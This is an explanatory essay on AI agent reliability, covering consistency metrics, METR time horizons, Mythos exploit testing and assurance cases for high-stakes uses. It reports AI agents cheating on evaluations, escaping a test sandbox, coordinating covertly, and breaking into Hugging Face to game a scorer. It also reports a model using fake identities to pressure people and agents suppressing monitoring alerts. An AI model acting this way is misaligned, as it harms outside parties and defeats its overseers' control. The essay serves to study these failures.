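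Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token, and the researchers set it to zero where possible. Results can still vary at zero, because servers process many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the next token. The researchers also tested five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed the names and formats in the tools' data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then checked the records for violations, such as failing to verify a customer's identity or refunding the wrong amount.

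Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended and there may be more ways to fail. Newer models were clearly better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but take them in a different order. Testing an agent only five times can also overstate its consistency, because it can get five identical results by chance. The erratic agent, whose true consistency is 0.36, would score about 0.49 on average over five attempts. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so the final version is the better source for these scores.

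Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Models' confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did this worse than older ones. A company could therefore have a newer agent whose average confidence roughly matches its accuracy and still not know which of its answers to check.

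Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts. The formula may also contribute, because it gives full marks to an agent that fails every time. For the same reason, consistency can stay flat while an agent becomes much more useful. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest. If the share it always succeeds on rises to 80 per cent, its consistency stays at 1 but its pass^5 rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Newer agents may therefore complete many more tasks dependably, even though the overall score rose only slightly.

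The predictability score has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if that accuracy is 50 per cent and 0.84 if it is 80 per cent, though the more accurate agent is no better at spotting its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability could be separated from capability in other ways.

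They also point out that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they used only one harness for each, and that the language model judging violations can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate the consistency of agents that perform best with more randomness. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, the margin of error on an 80 per cent success rate is about 15 percentage points, so small differences between models on that benchmark could easily be due to chance.

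### Would more capable models make reliability redundant?

In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should work on reliability as well as capability while models remain imperfect, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent and could correctly claim to be certain every time. But they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and expect this to remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

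That last point is less convincing for a particular job. Unlike benchmarks, an airline's refund requests don't get harder when better models come out. For a fixed job, agents may eventually become so capable that it no longer matters whether their failures are steady or erratic. But that would take very high accuracy. An agent with an independent 99 per cent chance of success on each request has only a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. The airline would also need to test the agent with its own customers' wording and its own tool failures, since high accuracy on one set of requests doesn't guarantee it on another.

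Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks an agent for ideas may want different ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues say people can leave out the measures that conflict with their purpose.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. It estimates this time for each task, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

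The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × 4^(−1/b).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons. According to the forum post *tdko's shortform*, GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes.

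A fivefold gap corresponds to a b of about 0.86. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of two hours and, if the curve kept the same shape, horizons of about 47 minutes at 90 per cent and 3 minutes at 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. It reports that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher levels. If so, the length of task that an agent can do dependably is growing about as fast as the 50 per cent horizon, but from a much lower starting point.

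A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about ten hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

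The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so it relied on estimated times for the rest.

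Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from models moving through this easier range.

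### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent horizon depends on how cheating is counted. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives about 71 hours, according to Tabbit's *METR*, a software vendor's summary of the results. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

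An agent's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice, and cheats its way to a passing result four times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the tester drops those runs. A change this large in the results for long tasks can move the fitted curve far beyond the task lengths that METR tested. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so 71 and 270 hours are both extrapolations.

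Someone deciding whether to use the agent should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the tests without working is no use to them. The 11.3-hour estimate is therefore the most relevant of the three, even though Sol might be able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Dropping the runs where it cheated doesn't show how often it would have succeeded honestly. An agent may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, and then the remaining runs overstate its ability.

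### Newer estimates and messier work

METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new collection of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

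In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that extrapolations from METR's data greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. The extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, and employees may give agents work that is hard in ways METR's tasks aren't. But if Naam is right, a company shouldn't use a benchmark horizon to decide how long an agent can safely work alone.

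These results don't show whether the newest agents are more consistent. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. His impression fits the gap that Rabanser and colleagues describe in older models, but measuring that gap in Astra would require repeated runs of the same tasks.

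### When a person checks the work

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. Suppose an airline's employees handle 1,000 refund requests a week at six minutes each, which takes 100 hours. An agent prepares the refunds with 90 per cent accuracy, and an employee spends a minute checking each one. If the employee catches 90 of the 100 mistakes and redoes those refunds by hand, the work takes about 26 hours and ten customers get the wrong amount. If the agent issues the refunds without a check, the airline saves all 100 hours but gets 100 refunds wrong.

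The benefit of checking depends on how easily the employee can spot a mistake. If it takes six minutes to check a refund properly, the agent saves no time. If the employee approves refunds without reading them, the agent is in effect acting alone. The acceptable number of mistakes depends on how serious they are. Industries such as aviation set far stricter limits for failures that could kill people.

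An airline could instead let the agent issue refunds when the agent reports high confidence and send the other requests to an employee. This only works if the agent reports lower confidence when it is wrong, and that ability didn't noticeably improve on GAIA. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer no warning when it wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

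The erratic agent from the start of this section would suit a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works. An airline can issue each refund only once, so the steady agent would suit it better, provided the airline can recognise the requests that the agent gets wrong and give them to an employee.

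## Can a system that often fails still be dangerous?

A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into computers is in much the same position as the programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works. Failed attempts matter little, and one success may be enough. An agent that is too unreliable to issue an airline's refunds could therefore still do a lot of damage.

### The arithmetic of rare success

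Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once (its pass@100) is 99.4 per cent. Ninety attempts are enough to reach 99 per cent.

Whether the attempts are worth making depends on what they cost and what happens when they fail. Suppose a break-in is worth V to a criminal, each attempt costs c, each failure costs a further L, and the chance of success is p. An attempt then pays off on average when pV is greater than c + (1 − p)L. If p is 0.05, V is $10,000 and c is $20, the criminal profits on average as long as a failure costs less than about $505. A criminal the police can't trace may lose nothing when an attempt fails. An agent with the same success rate would be useless for prescribing drugs in a hospital,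 where a failure could kill a patient.

The criminal can also see when a break-in has worked, but someone with a hundred designs for a new drug would need a laboratory to find out which works.

Real attempts are not independent. An agent may average 5 per cent because it succeeds half the time on one network in ten and never on the other nine. A hundred attempts on a network picked at random then have only a 10 per cent chance of success, because repetition doesn't help where there is no flaw that the agent can use. Some tests include many such targets. In ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, the designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked through the flaw named in the task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

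A criminal who doesn't care which network the agent breaks into can have it try 100 unrelated networks once each. The chance of at least one success is again 99.4 per cent, even though nine in ten networks are safe from this agent. An agent that is unlikely to breach any particular hospital can therefore be almost certain to breach at least one.

Attempts can also affect one another. A clumsy first attempt may alert a security team, which makes all the later ones less likely to succeed. But if an agent writes down what it learned from a failure and the next agent reads it, the next attempt is more likely to succeed.

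### Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because of what the model could do with software flaws. Instead, it gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before models with similar abilities became widely available (Anthropic, 2026).

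An attack on software usually takes two steps. The attacker finds a flaw, then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could do both in every major operating system and web browser. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later gave the model's ability to write exploits as a main reason for its restricted release.

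The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy of the model checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

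Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in Firefox and turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, using the same flaws, it produced 181 working exploits.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows that even a very low success rate can be worrying. The company runs its models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run causes. Mythos took full control of the program in ten cases, or about one in 700, all in fully patched software, while the two older models never did. A tester who tried only 100 of those starting points, chosen at random, would have had an 87 per cent chance of seeing no such success.

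The attempts were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this understates the real cost, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

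The researchers could easily recognise success because they concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these errors, so the researchers could rule out false reports. However, Mythos could not always exploit the errors it found. It failed to produce a working exploit for one in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart.

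Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped criminals. For some of the flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short string that is computed from a document and no longer matches if anyone alters it. Once the software's developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can release the document, and readers can use the hash to confirm that it existed in April. Until then, they have to trust the company about what the document says.

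### What the critics asked for

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was sceptical. In comments the institute published, she noted that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-alarm rates. She said that withholding the model suited the company's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to check its claims.

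The security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a similar complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 per cent of 198 flaws. Schneier and Lie called this impressive but incomplete, because it doesn't show how often the model flagged sound code. Other researchers had found that AI systems that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing but false ones in already corrected code. The 198 reports covered only the most severe findings, because Anthropic sorted them before sending any to its contractors.

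False alarms matter more for some uses than for others. A company defending its software has to pay an engineer to examine each report, and as with the sepsis alerts, most reports may be false if real flaws are rare. But a criminal can run each exploit and discard the ones that do nothing. A high false-alarm rate would therefore make Mythos less useful to defenders without making it much safer, unless sorting the output took more skill than the criminal had.

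Anthropic sent Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, 112 reports of memory errors found by the older Opus model, and all of them were genuine. A tool can confirm memory errors, but other flaws are harder to check. If a payment page accepts a negative amount and pays the customer, nothing crashes, and someone has to understand what the page is for to see the problem. Anthropic tested memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so the results may not extend to flaws that aren't.

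The requested comparison with existing tools would show how much Mythos adds. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, that every fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program millions of random files and waits for it to crash) had missed. This shows that Mythos can find something fuzzers miss, but a fair comparison would give both the same code and budget and count what each found. Schneier and Lie add that a security company, AISLE, reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. However, AISLE had shown those models the relevant piece of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole project.

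Schneier and Lie also worried about software that Anthropic had little reason to test, such as the software in medical devices and regional banking systems. Models tend to do worse on code unlike their training data, but an attacker who knows such a system well could make up for the model's weakness. If Anthropic's own staff got poor results with the model on this software, that would be weak evidence that the model is harmless in an expert's hands.

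### curl and Firefox

Organisations that tried Mythos on their own software had very different results. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, received five reports, of which one described a real, low-severity flaw and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

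In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos did not find any entirely new kind of flaw.

Both results can be accurate, because the number of flaws a model finds depends on how many there are to find. curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Firefox is far larger and does far more, so flaws could remain in more places. We can't tell from the number of flaws Mythos found how much is due to the model's skill and how much to the state of the code. That would require running an older model on the same version of Firefox, with the same budget, and comparing what the two models found.

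### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The UK's AISI had early access to the model and no product to sell. It called the model a "step up" in a field that was already improving fast, in a report partly reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI also found the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

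A system that often fails can still succeed if it gets several attempts. AISI reported that Mythos completed a full simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed in all ten. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In a real network, though, staff might notice the first failure and block that way in.

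Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two steps of an attack. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Epoch AI attributes claims that the two models were equal partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which could hide a difference.

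Epoch AI considered it unclear how much Mythos had improved the finding of flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and organisations that spend more on searching will find more flaws with any competent tool. The curl result suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and rating severity better.

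On this evidence, Anthropic's claim holds up well for exploits and less well for finding flaws. The critics were right to ask for comparisons, because Epoch AI could separate the two only after other organisations had published results. Anthropic's account still lacks a false-alarm rate, but this matters more for how much work defenders will save than for whether criminals could use the model.

The restriction has since loosened. Anthropic now offers three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work.

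### Acting on what nobody can rule out

OpenAI withheld a language model before Anthropic did. In February 2019, it declined to release the largest version of GPT-2, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A reader who commented on Schneier's article in 2026 called Anthropic's claim "pure marketing hype", like OpenAI's claim about GPT-2.

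The comparison is a good reason not to treat a company's caution as proof of danger. But OpenAI's fear in 2019 was a forecast of what people might do with fluent text, which nobody could settle in a laboratory. Researchers can test an exploit directly by running it and checking whether it takes over a computer.

Since then, developers have written rules for deciding when to hold back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for its coming model Astra. It had not shown that Astra had reached that level. It still expanded its testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model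 citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A rule like this reverses the usual burden of proof, which falls on whoever claims that a system can do something. Under a precautionary threshold, the developer has to treat the system as capable until the evidence shows otherwise.

Such evidence is hard to get when rare successes matter. If a model fails in all of 20 independent attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 14 per cent. At that confidence level, n failures in a row rule out success rates above roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 failures to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Even then, the result holds only for the harness and budget the testers used.

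The case for acting earlier depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that delaying a release by a month costs $50 million, and that the delay would prevent $1 billion in damage if the model has the dangerous capability. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that the model has the capability is above 5 per cent, but a developer who waited for proof would release the model even if the chance were 50 per cent.

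The phrase "cannot rule out" is weak because a developer can say it about almost anything it hasn't tested properly. The phrase also makes a product sound impressive. A threshold is more credible if the developer says in advance what evidence would lift the restriction and lets outsiders run some of the tests.

The uncertainty about Astra lasted less than a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported more tests and concluded that the model does meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI defines this threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

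Two days later, OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, so the threshold set conditions on the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI warned that these protections may flag legitimate activity by mistake and slow or stop a customer's task, even one unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

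### The Hugging Face breach

While OpenAI was developing Astra, agents in one of its tests broke into another company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave this incident and Astra's early results as its reasons for strengthening safeguards during training.

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The agents had been working on ExploitGym tasks in a sandbox, an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol drove a small part.

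According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face confirmed the break-in with its own reconstruction from about 17,600 recorded actions. It found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

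Wijk and colleagues from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, found that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages through an internal software store, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The 700 attempts were not independent, because when one agent found a method that worked, it posted it and hundreds of others took it up. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined in. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Failures in this group raised the chance that a later attempt would succeed, so multiplying the agents' individual chances of failure would have made the group look much less dangerous than it was.

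Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, recalled in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that some of the agents' attempts looked clumsy, and that the number of simultaneous attempts showed this was no ordinary human attack. He said no critical data was stolen.

Several hundred agents caused a serious breach at a company because they misunderstood a test they were trying to cheat on, and the attack didn't help them cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. In their written reasoning, they assumed that this program would read their records to check how they had got each answer, but Wijk and colleagues report that this assumption was wrong. The agents searched Hugging Face largely for clues about the scoring program, and their activity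 declined when they found nothing useful.

This independent investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and relied on the company for records. The researchers took no payment, but they agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. They say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they analysed it with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and for that the public has mainly OpenAI's own account and the claims of its opponents in court.

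### Other incidents and later findings

Like OpenAI's model, an Anthropic Mythos model acted on outsiders during a test. AISI reported that the model created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving harmful changes to an open-source project, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also mentions OpenAI's October reports that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California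 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. AISI's report on the Mythos model supports his point that OpenAI is not alone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Mythos's developer had taken reasonable precautions.

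### Real power or poor containment

These incidents can be read as evidence that AI agents have real power. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet or Hugging Face's servers. They got there by finding and exploiting flaws, including some that the software's makers didn't know about. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised software store offline. It then blocked the weaknesses it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. This is hard to explain if an agent's power is only what people choose to give it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests.

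The other reading is mainly about the people in charge. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of building agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* likewise treats "poorly contained" agents as the new threat, and describes Hugging Face as the agents' shortcut to a better test score.

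Much of OpenAI's own report supports this second reading. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the software store since May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many with impossible tasks, and connected them to a shared service. It didn't detect the July activity until the 19th, six days after the attack ended. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' actions as unsafe.

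The agents' capability explains why they escaped the sandbox. A much weaker model would probably have stayed inside, even with the same flaws around it and the same inattentive staff. Poor containment explains why the attack happened in that test, grew so large and went on for days. If OpenAI had stopped the test in June, 700 agents couldn't have joined an attack.

The two readings also imply different remedies. If the problem is capability, developers should slow down or train models that don't look for a way out when a task is impossible. If the problem is containment, they should build better sandboxes and monitor them more closely. An experiment could distinguish the two readings by running the same agents in a stronger sandbox and weaker agents in the old one, though neither sandbox should be connected to real systems.

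The closest thing to such an experiment happened by accident. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. If that account is right, the new measures didn't stop the agent from leaving its sandbox, but they made detection far quicker and may have limited the harm.

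A list of permissions does not fully describe what agents this capable can access. A company that lets an agent read one folder also exposes every system the agent could reach by exploiting a flaw in the software around that folder. A weak model can reach little beyond what it is permitted to access. But when a model can find unknown flaws, the rule of least privilege protects other systems only if the barrier enforcing it can withstand the agent's attempts to get through.

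## What evidence should come before use in high-stakes settings?

OpenAI learned that its sandbox was too weak when agents got out of it. Engineers who work on aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals have to look for such weaknesses before anyone's life depends on the system. This process, called assurance, produces evidence and an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and independent assessors check both.

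### A model that drafts medication orders

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft medication orders. A doctor writes a note about what the patient needs, and the model turns it into an order with a drug, a dose and a schedule. The doctor signs the order and a pharmacist checks it. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.)

The hospital first has to state the use precisely. It might limit the model to adult inpatients and 300 common drugs, exclude chemotherapy, and require a doctor's signature on every order. The AI Now Institute argues that systems in safety-critical fields can be evaluated only for particular uses, not "in the abstract". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by the institute's Khlaaf and Myers West, compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no general test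 for vehicles. If the hospital later wants to use the model for children, whose doses often depend on weight, its evidence about adults won't be enough. Letting patients consult the model directly would be another use, since members of the public often fail to get the right answer from a model that can produce it.

Next, the hospital lists the ways the system could hurt someone. In failure modes and effects analysis, it takes each part in turn and works out how that part could fail and what would follow. The model could write milligrams instead of micrograms, which is a thousandfold overdose. It could confuse two drugs with similar names, miss an allergy, or replace a deliberately unusual dose with the usual one. The software around it could attach a correct order to the wrong patient. In fault tree analysis, the hospital starts from the harm and works back to its causes. For a dangerous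 order to reach a patient, the model has to draft it, the doctor has to sign it and the pharmacist has to let it through.

The hospital then decides how much risk is tolerable. Suppose it will accept one dangerous order reaching a patient per 100,000 orders. If doctors catch 70 per cent of the model's dangerous drafts and pharmacists catch two-thirds of the rest, one in ten gets through, so the model may produce a dangerous draft at most once in 10,000 orders. If pharmacists catch only a third of what doctors miss, one in five gets through and the limit becomes one in 20,000. The lower catch rate is plausible, because an error that looks normal to a doctor may also look normal to a pharmacist. Even when the risk is tolerable, engineers try to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", so the hospital should still fix any problem that is easy to fix.

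Engineers divide the evidence into verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, and validation, which shows that it does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. A benchmark score is a small part of verification. If one model scores 95 per cent on an exam about drug doses and another scores 60, the hospital can drop the weaker one without further work. But even a perfect score on 500 questions is consistent with an error rate of about one in 170, far above the limit of one in 10,000, and an exam doesn't test whether the software picks the right patient. Wrong answers may suggest hazards to look for, but the hospital can't work out from the score what use to allow or how much risk to accept.

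The hospital needs to validate the model with its own notes, staff and software. It could run the model silently for a month while doctors write orders as usual, as three Boston hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model. Pharmacists would then examine every case where the model's draft differed from the doctor's order. Testers could also reword notes to see whether the model's draft changes, and plant wrong drafts in a simulation to measure how many the staff catch. These tests partly cover the Princeton team's four dimensions of agent reliability.

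A safety case combines the evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is sound. For example, pharmacists may catch two-thirds of the errors during a simulation but far fewer during a busy night shift.

Someone who gains nothing from the purchase should then check the safety case, with access to the data behind it. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model were much better than Michigan's, largely because the company had defined sepsis differently, and an outsider is more likely to question a choice like that.

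After installation, the hospital has to keep counting dangerous drafts. At 1,000 orders a day, a model exactly at the allowed limit produces three a month on average. It would produce eight or more by chance in only about 1 per cent of months, so the hospital could switch the model off if it counts eight in a month. It should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What rare failures demand

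The hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 drafts are dangerous. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so n clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to the success rate of break-ins after n failed attempts.

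Each failure increases the number of trials needed. With one failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. With two failures, it would need about 63,000.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If one order in 1,000 calls for an unusual dose, 30,000 orders include about 30 such cases. Even no errors on those 30 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent. The model could meet its overall limit even if it got one unusual dose in ten wrong. The hospital would have to collect many more orders for unusual doses and test them separately.

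Testing alone can't establish the low failure rates that aviation requires. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without one, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for over 340 years. Engineers reach such low rates partly by combining components. If two independent controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, and 300,000 hours without a failure are enough to test each one.

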